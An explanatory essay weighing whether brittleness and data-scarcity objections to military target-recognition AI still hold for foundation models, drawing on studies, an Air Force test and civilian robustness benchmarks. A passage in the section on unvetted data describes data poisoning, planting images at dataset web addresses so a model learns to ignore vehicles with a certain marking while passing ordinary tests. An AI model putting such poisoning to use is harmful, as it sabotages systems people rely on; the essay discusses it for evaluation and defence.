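# Do the brittleness and data-hunger objections to military AI still hold for foundation models?

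## How trained models fail on new data, and what a foundation model is

One military use of machine learning is automatic target recognition (ATR), which means finding and identifying objects in images from drones, satellites and radars. The software first picks out the parts of a large image that may contain a target, then assigns each one a class, such as "oil tanker". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reviews ATR that uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground at night and through cloud. The requirements it lists include accuracy and the ability to handle new kinds of target, new sensors and unfamiliar imaging conditions with few or no labeled examples.

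Skeptics of machine learning in war make three objections. The brittleness objection is that a model fails when conditions in use differ from those in its training data. The data objection is that training takes many labeled examples from combat, and hardly any exist. The transfer objection is that what a model learns in one theater does not carry over to another. A theater is a region of operations with its own terrain, climate, equipment and opponent.

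The objections date from a time when military AI mostly meant narrow models, each trained on labeled examples for one task. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) defined a brittle system as one that works well within some bounds and poorly outside them. The researcher Missy Cummings used the word similarly that year, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers have since turned to foundation models, which they pretrain on very large, broad datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Whether the objections still hold depends on how each kind of model learns and on what "brittle" and "data-hungry" mean, since each word covers several problems.

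### What a narrow model's accuracy measures

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, began with narrow models. It used convolutional neural networks, a type of image-processing network, to recognize and classify targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

To build a model of this kind, people collect images and attach the correct class, the label, to each. The model itself is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns the pixels of an image into a probability for each class. Training software adjusts the weights to make the average penalty for wrong answers as small as possible:

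$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model and $l$ the penalty. The sum covers only the $n$ training images. A model with enough weights can bring the average penalty close to zero by memorizing them, which would not help it label new images. Developers therefore keep a test set of labeled images out of training and measure accuracy on it.

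The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that about 10,000 test images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. This assumes that the test images are a random draw from the same population as the images the model will process in use. When that assumption fails, which is called distribution shift, the one-point margin no longer indicates how far the model's accuracy in use will be from its test accuracy.

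Take an invented case. A vehicle detector is right 95% of the time in desert scenes and 40% of the time in snow. In a theater where desert makes up 90% of scenes and snow the other 10%, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. Move it to a theater with the proportions reversed and the score is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.5%. Not one weight has changed. Now add a second detector, also invented, that is worse in desert but loses little in snow:

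| | Desert scenes | Snow scenes | Theater with 90% desert | Theater with 90% snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 45.5% |
| Second detector | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 80.5% |

A buyer who tests both detectors in the desert theater will pick the first, which then performs poorly in snow. The single score hides this weakness, but the desert test set contains some snow scenes, and a tester who reported them separately would have found it. If the test set had contained no snow, the first detector would have scored 95%, and no analysis of the results could have revealed the problem. Researchers who work with civilian images use a related measure, effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

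### Three ways for the data to change

In the desert and snow example, only the images change; a tank in snow is still a tank. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) isolates the effect with a drone simulator, which renders images from the same positions in clear weather and then in rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. A new sensor has the same effect. A radar that operates in a different frequency band, or points down at a steeper angle, produces a different picture of the same vehicle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add less obvious causes: a camera that starts to blur, a mounting that wears and vibrates, and training data that leave out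 conditions too dangerous or expensive to record.

Sometimes only the frequency of the classes changes, while the images of each class look the same as before. This is called label shift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of trucks. If half of the vehicles in the test set are tanks, then 95% of the vehicles it flags are tanks. Far behind the front, perhaps one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. The model's error rates are the same there, but only about 16% of the vehicles it flags are tanks, because trucks far outnumber them. An operator would reasonably call this model unreliable, even though it can tell a tank from a truck as well as before.

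The third possibility is concept shift, in which the meaning of a label changes. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones launched from cargo trucks parked nearby. According to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, operatives hid the drones in wooden cabins on standard trucks, Russian drivers delivered them without knowing what they carried, and the roofs opened by remote control. Before the attack, "civilian truck" was the right label for such a vehicle, and it was fair to infer that the vehicle was harmless. Afterwards, a truck that looked the same in an image could be a launcher. Arms makers now sell products based on this idea. Sprenger (2026), in *Rheinmetall pitches shipping container that can spit out swarms of attack drones*, reported on a container that holds 18 attack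 drones.

For a change in the inputs, *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a correction that needs no new labels. Developers collect unlabeled images from the new setting, estimate how much more often each kind of image occurs there than in the training data, and retrain with each old example weighted by that ratio. The method fails if the new setting contains a kind of image that never occurred in training, because the ratio is then infinite. A detector therefore needs at least a few snow scenes in its training data for the method to help it work in snow.

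Changes in class frequency are easier to correct, provided that no new classes appear. Developers know from the old test data how often the model mistakes each class for another. They can combine these error rates with the model's raw output in the new setting to calculate the true proportions. For a sudden change of meaning, the textbook offers little beyond new labels and training from scratch. Even that would not be enough in the truck case if the launcher and the ordinary truck look identical from above. Telling them apart would require evidence other than pictures, such as where the truck came from or why it is parked beside a bomber base.

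A move to a new theater usually brings several of these changes together: different terrain and weather, a different mix of vehicles, and perhaps an opponent who uses civilian objects in new ways. Hodge and colleagues describe a civilian parallel in self-driving cars, for which engineers specify the intended operating conditions. A car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions, so none of the safety evidence applies. The transfer objection is therefore best read as brittleness and label shortage occurring together, and a foundation model could plausibly help with one part of it but not another.

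### Pretraining

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Foundation models build on an older idea, transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and reuse what it has learned on another. Developers had already been pretraining image models on large labeled collections for at least a decade, but the cost of labeling limited this approach.

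Self-supervised learning removes that limit by deriving the training signal from the data themselves. In language, software deletes a word from a sentence and trains the model to predict it from the words around it. The deleted word is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the sentence. For images, one of the two main families of methods hides patches of a picture and trains the model to reconstruct them. The other makes several altered versions of the same picture (cropped, flipped, blurred) and trains the model to produce similar outputs for all of them, which requires it to respond to the picture's content and ignore the alterations.

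Such training produces a feature extractor, which converts any image into a list of numbers, called features, so that images with similar content get similar lists. It has no classes until somebody adds them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents a feature extractor from Meta that outperforms specialized models on a broad range of visual tasks without any change to its weights. Meta pretrained it on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of vision models on ultrasound scans.

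A second kind of pretraining uses captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained a model called CLIP to match the two. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which output lists of numbers of the same length. In each batch of $N$ image-text pairs, training moves the two lists of each real pair closer together and those of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations further apart. The team used batches of 32,768 pairs, so CLIP had to pick out each image's caption from more than 32,000 wrong ones.

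This matters for the data objection because a classifier with fixed categories needs new labeled images for each category added, while CLIP needs only the category's name. Models trained on images and text together are called vision-language models, and many later ones can also describe a scene in sentences.

Both kinds of pretraining widen the range of conditions in the training data, so models meet fewer wholly new situations in use, but neither eliminates distribution shift. A billion photographs from the web will include plenty of snow but hardly any radar images. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from Dutch and Swedish defense laboratories, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) note that even large foundation models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in specialized fields. They add that models like CLIP may suit thermal imagery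 poorly because they were trained mainly on ordinary color pictures.

### Ways to adapt a pretrained model

Zero-shot use is the least demanding option because it needs no labeled images and no further training, but it requires a vision-language model. The user types a description of each class, such as "a photo of a tank" and "a photo of a truck". The model converts the image and each description to lists of numbers, then gives the image the label whose list is closest to its own.

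With a few labeled examples per class (few-shot use), a developer can leave the feature extractor unchanged and put a simple classifier on top of it. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar labeled one, so it needs no training. A linear classifier, or linear probe, learns how much each feature should count toward each class. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Inkawhich (2025) counted about 30,000 trainable weights in a linear probe on a mid-sized model with 86 million weights. Fixed features suit hardware on which nobody can update the main network. They also provide the clearest test of what pretraining achieved, since almost everything the system can do must come from the features.

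Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) goes further and alters the network's internal processing. The developer freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the large weight tables. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. In a network of this size, one large table has 768 × 768 entries, or roughly 590,000, while the two thin tables together have 4,608 at rank 3, the setting Inkawhich chose. His LoRA models had 1.35 million trainable weights, of which 1.24 million were in the two-layer classifier on top.

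Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, here 87 million. It takes the most computing and can adapt the model most thoroughly, but when labeled examples are few, a model with so many adjustable weights may memorize them, the same problem narrow models have. A claim that "a foundation model" works or fails on military images means little until one knows which of these methods the testers used, because the same network can be useless with fixed features and quite good after fine-tuning.

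### Three kinds of data hunger

The data objection is usually about labeled data, which is where pretraining helps most. Inkawhich says pretraining usually reduces the number of labeled examples needed per class from thousands to tens or hundreds. For 40 types of vehicle, that could mean labeling perhaps 4,000 images instead of 40,000 or more. But even a hundred labeled images of an opponent's new vehicle may be hard to get, particularly from the right sensor.

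Separately, pretraining requires unlabeled data from that same sensor. Inkawhich assembled about 110,000 radar images from nine public datasets for his basic pretraining set, while DINOv3 was trained on about 15,000 times as many photographs. He concluded that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled". Unlabeled images are easier to obtain than labeled ones because a radar can collect them in peacetime and nobody has to annotate them. Inkawhich points to commercial radar satellites, some of whose operators offer free images. But peacetime collection will miss whatever an opponent keeps hidden until war.

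Testing a foundation model still requires labeled data from the conditions in which it will operate, a need people tend to forget when they say that these models have solved the data problem. Hofmeijer and colleagues write that large and representative military datasets are often too expensive or infeasible to acquire. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends separate measurements for data like the training data and for data that vary somewhat from it. It also recommends checking whether the model can recognize inputs that are altogether different.

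Testers also have to keep these images out of training, and pretraining makes it harder to define what that means. Two of Inkawhich's models were pretrained on unlabeled copies of images that appeared in some of his tests. He defends this as realistic, since a force may well have unlabeled images from a new theater before it has to classify them. But he asks researchers to report such results separately from those of models that have seen no images from the theater.

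With 100 labeled snow scenes, testers can measure a model's accuracy in snow only to within about ten percentage points, and with 400, to within about five. Measuring accuracy to within one point in each of ten conditions takes about 100,000 labeled images, regardless of how the developers trained the model.

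## The argument that military AI is brittle and short of data, and the reply to it

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made the fullest case that war lacks what machine learning needs. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has made prediction easier and so raised the value of the good data and clear judgment it depends on, much as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Both are scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important there.

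### Cheap prediction and scarce data

Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), explains the reasoning at length. It treats a decision as a combination of data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as naming the object in an image or forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth.

Suppose a model reports a probability $p$ that a truck is a disguised missile launcher. Destroying a launcher is worth $G$ to the commander, and destroying a civilian truck costs $L$. A strike then makes sense only if

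$$pG > (1-p)L$$

If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a right one is good ($L = 4$), the probability $p$ that a strike is right must exceed 80% for it to do more good than harm on average. A better model estimates $p$ more accurately, but it does not determine $L$, about which officers, allies and voters may disagree.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is:

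| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

If pretraining reduces the data a task requires, some tasks move from the right-hand column to the left, but none moves from the bottom row to the top. This would matter most for targeting, where a machine may have a clear instruction but too little data to follow it safely.

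Some of the argument's premises apply to foundation models more fully than others. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat machine learning as prediction and nothing more, and Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, extends this to ChatGPT and image generators, which also work by statistical prediction. The extension is fair, but the premise now rules out less than it seemed to, since systems built on predicting the next word can write working software.

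The premise about data depends much more on the type of model. In the 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay write that nobody can rely on a machine's prediction about a situation for which there are no data. This is close to true for a narrow model, which needs labeled examples of the same vehicles, recorded by the same sensor in the same sort of terrain. It is unclear how similar the data have to be for a pretrained model. A billion web photographs include very little winter combat but plenty of snow, forest and trucks, and only experiments can show whether that is similar enough.

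Other premises are about war itself and hold whatever model an army buys. Wars are rare, no two are alike, and exercises leave out many of the surprises of combat, although this affects a model less if it needs fewer labels. Judgment is still difficult. Opponents still have an incentive to change any problem that AI has become good at solving, though a more general model may force them to change it further.

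Lindsay also works through eight conditions that, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, make a task suitable for machine learning. The task should have:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large datasets that pair the two
- clear goals and feedback
- no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge
- no need for a detailed explanation of the decision
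- some tolerance for error
- a pattern that does not change quickly
- no need for physical dexterity

He finds that war makes nearly all of these conditions hard to meet, though tolerance for error is a partial exception. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell drew up the list in 2017, and parts of it are out of date. Self-supervised learning reduces the need for paired datasets, and language models now work through long chains of reasoning. The condition that the pattern should not change quickly is much less dated.

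That condition reflects a worry older than machine learning. Lindsay traces it to David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defense program of the 1980s. Parnas argued that the program's software would depend on assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, and that the enemy could change some of these on the day of battle. He was writing about software built from hand-written rules. Pretraining may help a model cope with a new kind of decoy, but it cannot supply examples of one the enemy has kept hidden.

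Lindsay accepts that armed forces already use automated sensors, loitering munitions and armed drones. He argues that automation succeeds where institutions have made a problem stable and well defined. This is plausible but hard to test, since one can call almost any task well defined once a machine has mastered it. Data problems can also arise without any fault in the model. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US military missed a note in its records that one target was a school.

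Some skeptics limited their claims to narrow models from the start. The research organization CNA (2020) wrote that "narrow AI" performs well only on focused, well-defined tasks, and that the risk of using it grows as problems become messier.

### Cummings's explanation of brittleness

In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, Cummings, a former naval aviator, tries to explain why image-recognition models fail. She writes that an algorithm must be trained on tens of thousands of similar images to recognize a stop sign. It learns to associate certain mathematical relationships in those images with the label. Snow on a lane marking or a branch across a sign disturbs those relationships, and the algorithm no longer recognizes an object that any driver would.

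Cummings (2021) makes a longer version of the argument in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, using a distinction from cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory input. Top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what is missing, as when a driver infers where a snow-covered lane runs. Cummings argues that machine learning is capable of only bottom-up reasoning. One of her examples is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a truck that was slowly backing up. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse.

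She anticipates the reply that developers just need more examples and calls it "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". Each new sensor or set of operating conditions requires another large round of data collection, and she doubts that anyone can keep this up.

Her argument about workload is weaker now than in 2020. If pretraining cuts the labels needed per class to tens or hundreds, as Inkawhich estimates, then adding a new sensor takes much less work, provided the pretrained features suit it. Her argument about top-down reasoning does not depend on the number of labels, but it is harder to test. Some models are pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, which is at least close to filling in a hidden lane marking. Whether this counts as reasoning matters much less to a military user than how much accuracy a model loses when snow or netting covers half of a vehicle.

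Most of Cummings's cases come from roads and hospitals, and they show that failures happen but not how often. Lohn, writing in 2020, was less sure about the general pattern. He argued that testers cannot assume either that deep networks work well within their bounds or that they work poorly outside them, so testers have to measure performance on out-of-distribution data.

### The Air Force test

The best-known military example is an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data, its accuracy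 was about 25%, but it reported 90% confidence.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of targets all changed at once, and Simpson did not say how much each contributed to the failure. If the program failed because a missile on its launcher looks quite different from above, that would be brittleness. But if the developers had built the program to find one missile per image, that design alone would make it miss most of a group.

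The public account also leaves out the type of model, the number of images and the exact score under the original conditions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much accuracy the program lost. The meaning of "25%" is unclear too. That score would be no better than guessing if the program had to choose among four types of missile, but far above chance if it had to locate missiles in a large scene. If there were only 20 test images, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

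Later news reports have added to the confusion. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the program as looking for a surface-to-air missile, which is a different kind of weapon. In 2026 Military Times reported that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described an experiment.

Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. In the launcher example, a commander who requires 80% certainty would strike every time the program reported 90%. If the program were right 90% of the time, each strike would be worth $0.9G - 0.1 \times 4G = 0.5G$ on average. If it were right 25% of the time, the average would be $-2.75G$. A commander can work around a weak model if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, for instance by sending doubtful cases to an analyst, but this program's confidence did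 not. A classifier typically calculates its confidence by comparing the classes it knows, so a high figure may mean only that "missile" fitted better than the alternatives, even if the image resembled nothing in training.

The test shows that a failure of this kind can happen and that reported confidence may not reveal it. It does not show how common such failures are or whether a foundation model would have done better. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defenders of foundation models can accept that diagnosis and offer a model trained on much broader data.

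### Data that go out of date

Distribution shift also affects AI that doesn't depend on cameras or weather. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study requested by the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found it in standard datasets for two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intruders and identifying malicious software. They concluded that it significantly limits how well AI performs both.

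They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to see how a model's performance changes over time. In a simple version, a tester trains the model on records from one period and measures its accuracy on each later one. The tester treats the rate at which accuracy falls as the data's decay rate and uses it to estimate a shelf life, the time until developers must completely retrain the system. A hypothetical detector that starts at 96% accuracy, loses one percentage point a month and has to stay above 90% would have a shelf life of six months.

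As a further check, Steier and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the values of a single measurement, such as the length of a network connection, in old and new data:

$$D = \max_x |F_{old}(x) - F_{new}(x)|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of records with a value of $x$ or less. If 70% of last year's connections lasted under ten seconds and only 40% of this year's do, $D$ is at least 0.3. The test needs no labels, so a military unit could run it on live data. But it detects only changes in the inputs, so it can't show whether the model's accuracy has fallen, and it misses cases where the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed.

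The RAND study also links brittleness to the shortage of data. When only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which caps performance. If analysts can label 1,000 examples a month and each stays useful for six months, they will never have more than about 6,000 useful examples, even with ten years of archives.

Frequent retraining helps only partly. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested detectors of malicious Android apps and found that accuracy fell as the gap between training and test dates grew, both on ordinary samples and on samples altered to evade detection. Retraining on a growing set of data reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it.

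Malware is an extreme case of a changing target, because attackers can rewrite it in an afternoon and have a strong incentive to. A tank's hull stays the same for decades, though its crew can add a cage or a net overnight. The cybersecurity results are therefore a better guide to what an adapting opponent can do to a model than to how the model would perform if moved from desert to snow.

### The reply from broad pretraining

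Defenders of foundation models can agree that combat data are scarce, because they argue that a model can learn most of what it needs from other data. Lighting, weather, viewing angle and background vary far more across a billion photographs than across any collection of combat images. A pretrained model should therefore already have features that stay fairly stable when these conditions change. It then needs labeled examples only to learn which features go with the word "tank", and a few dozen or a few hundred may be enough. On this view, Simpson's program failed because it had learned what a missile looks like and what an oblique view looks like from the same limited images, and could not separate the two.

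This is a version of the "more examples" reply that Cummings rejected, but here the extra examples already exist, and nobody has to drive a sensor around to collect them or pay people to label them. But they are mostly ordinary photographs, so the reply is much stronger for color cameras than for radar or thermal sensors.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite and aerial images, defends military AI against these objections in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). She writes that foundation models have already reduced the need for large purpose-built labeled datasets and allow systems to generalize across sensors and environments. For evidence, she cites an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a Pentagon strategy document, but no experiment. She also considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption.

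Yet Pierson calls data constraints and classification rules the most persistent barrier to wider use. Mission imagery is scattered across organizations and classification levels, and developers often cannot get the images they need to retrain a model as an opponent adapts. The problem is worst in targeting. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and those labels need constant updating as crews modify their vehicles and use camouflage. Pierson wants the United States to field these systems faster, which makes her account of their limits somewhat more credible.

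She also describes tasks for which the shortage of combat labels matters less. Change detection compares new images of a place with an established baseline and flags differences, so it can draw attention to a new building or an unusual gathering of ships without a labeled picture of either. Pierson argues that China's automated monitoring of the South China Sea is useful because it is continuous, and that it does not have to classify every vessel perfectly. Skeptics can therefore be right about choosing targets while defenders are right about deciding where an analyst should look first.

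### Unvetted data and new weaknesses

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal reject the idea that commercial foundation models solve the military's problem. They write that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. They think that this is why AI companies are fine-tuning "general" models on military data, and that narrow models built for one military purpose are more effective at it.

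The claim is hard to test when stated that flatly. Nobody can easily say what lies outside a distribution of a billion images, and if every success counts as proof that the task was inside it, no result could refute the claim. It becomes testable once someone names the new condition beforehand, such as a sensor or vehicle absent from pretraining. Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples of harm, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, do not help settle whether the claim is true because, as they acknowledge, these are not foundation models.

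Their argument about security is stronger. Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. Commercial foundation models lack such a record for their data and for the many people who select examples or rate the model's answers. An opponent could tamper with a model through either the data or these people. For example, large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address also controls the image that developers download from it. An attacker could plant images at these addresses to try to teach a model to ignore vehicles with a certain marking. This is called data poisoning, and the poisoned model could perform normally in every test that did not include the marking.

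Skeptics argue that the main advantage of pretraining, the variety of its data, is also a weakness, because that variety requires more data than an army can inspect. An army can check 4,000 labeled images one by one, but not a billion. Armed forces could build foundation models purely from their own data, which would be easier to trace, but they would lose much of the variety, and Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that such models would be any less prone to error. They cite research showing that data poisoning is practical, though how often opponents will manage to poison a military system cannot be determined by argument alone.

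### Where the two sides expect different results

None of these authors commits to a numerical forecast, but their positions imply different results in several tests that researchers can run:

| What testers measure | If the skeptics are right | If the defenders are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under new conditions, for a narrow and a pretrained model that score equally on familiar data | Both lose about the same | The pretrained model loses clearly less |
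| Labeled examples needed per class for a new sensor or vehicle | Close to what a narrow model needs | Tens or hundreds, where a narrow model needs thousands |
| Accuracy in a new theater before anyone has labeled data there | Little better than a narrow model's | Well above a narrow model's |
| Accuracy over time against an opponent who adapts | Falls about as fast as a narrow model's | Falls more slowly, or recovers after a small update |

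For a fair comparison, both models need the same labeled examples, and the test images must not have been part of pretraining. Testers should also report results for each sensor and task separately. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always carry over to others. The same caution applies to rebuttals, since a good result on drone photographs would not answer the objection for radar.

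A model's confidence needs to be tested separately from its accuracy. Simpson's remarks suggest that a model's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses, and nothing in the case for broad pretraining implies that this will stop. A pretrained model could be right more often in a new theater and still give no warning when it is wrong.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning, because the testers do not know which marking or phrase triggers the planted behavior. Researchers can instead plant poisoned examples in the pretraining data, fine-tune the model on clean military images, and check whether the behavior survives.

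Evidence for or against Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim about judgment should come from how armed forces organize themselves, not from accuracy tests. They predict that forces relying on AI will become more complex and give junior personnel more responsibility. In their National Interest essay *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, written early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they observed that AI was mostly used there in supporting roles such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and commercial logistics. They expected the most promising military uses to remain those with civilian counterparts. Widespread and reliable use of AI to find and strike targets at the front would be evidence against that expectation.

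## Benchmarks on civilian images: does larger pretraining reduce failure on new data?

Civilian researchers have run one of the tests on which skeptics and defenders expect different results. They took a narrow model and a pretrained model that scored equally on familiar photographs, then compared them on unfamiliar ones. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the standard test of image recognition. Its training set has about 1.28 million pictures of things like dogs, bananas and pay phones. These aren't combat images, but they are public, so researchers can remove some of them, retrain a model and find out why it succeeds or fails.

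### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argued that robustness needs a measure separate from accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Among models trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on shifted images very closely.

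They drew a line through the ordinary models' scores for each type of shift. If $x$ is a model's standard accuracy, the line gives its expected accuracy on the shifted images, $\beta(x)$:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the distance between its actual score and the line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{shifted}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{standard}(f))$$

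A model with $\rho = 0$ loses as much accuracy as other models of its quality. A training technique can raise $\rho$ while making the model less accurate on both sets of images, so a positive value is not enough to make the technique worthwhile. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes accuracy on the shifted images.

In 2020 the results favored the skeptics. Most techniques meant to make models robust did not make them more robust to naturally occurring shifts in the data. More training data helped in some cases, but not by much. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 300 million images from Google lost a fraction of a point. Models that coped well with noise, blur or fog added by software were often no better on photographs that differed naturally. A force that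 tests its detectors only with simulated fog may therefore get scores that don't hold in real fog.

### CLIP against a narrow model of equal accuracy

A year later Radford and colleagues reported a far larger gain. They compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with ResNet-101, a narrow network trained on ImageNet's labels. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but their scores on five related sets were very different:

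| Test images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected in the same way) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet (odd angles, positions and backgrounds) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, patterns and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
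| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a similar network got them wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

ResNet-101 is an ordinary model, so its score on each set is a reasonable estimate of $\beta(76.2\%)$. CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet is therefore roughly 72.3 − 32.6 = 39.7 points.

ObjectNet is the most relevant benchmark to the Air Force test, in which the viewing angle changed. On ObjectNet, ResNet-101 lost more than half of its accuracy, while CLIP lost little. The ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R results deserve less weight. ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because a model similar to ResNet-101 had misclassified them, so ResNet-101's 2.7% accuracy was almost guaranteed. ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, which makes it easier and explains how CLIP could score higher there than on ImageNet.

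People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so any accuracy a model loses on ImageNetV2 counts as brittleness. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points. Pretraining halved that loss for CLIP, which still loses about 6.

### Variety of data, not quantity

CLIP was trained on more images than earlier models, and those images were more varied and came with captions. It also used a different penalty for wrong answers and took its categories as text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

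To test whether captions make a model more robust, researchers recovered the original text that photographers had posted on Flickr with 463,622 of ImageNet's pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The two were about equally robust, so the captions alone had not improved robustness. Dataset size was not the cause of the robustness either, because earlier experiments had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

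The remaining explanation was the variety of the images. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use images that nobody had sorted into categories. For a military developer, this means that collecting more of the same kind of image is a poor way to reduce brittleness. Another million frames from the same drone over the same desert should improve a detector's accuracy there, but it would probably still lose as much accuracy in snow as one would expect of a model of its quality.

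### Whether CLIP had seen such images before

Varied training data could help by teaching a model features that work even on kinds of image it has never seen, or simply by including the kinds of image in the test. Some conditions in war have no counterpart on the web, and only the first effect could help with those.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They combined about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, with ImageNet's own. They then deleted 8.3 million pictures that resembled the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test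 would have scored about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept most of its advantage.

CLIP still did better on sketches that resembled its training data. It correctly labeled up to 69% of sketches with near-duplicates in that data, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

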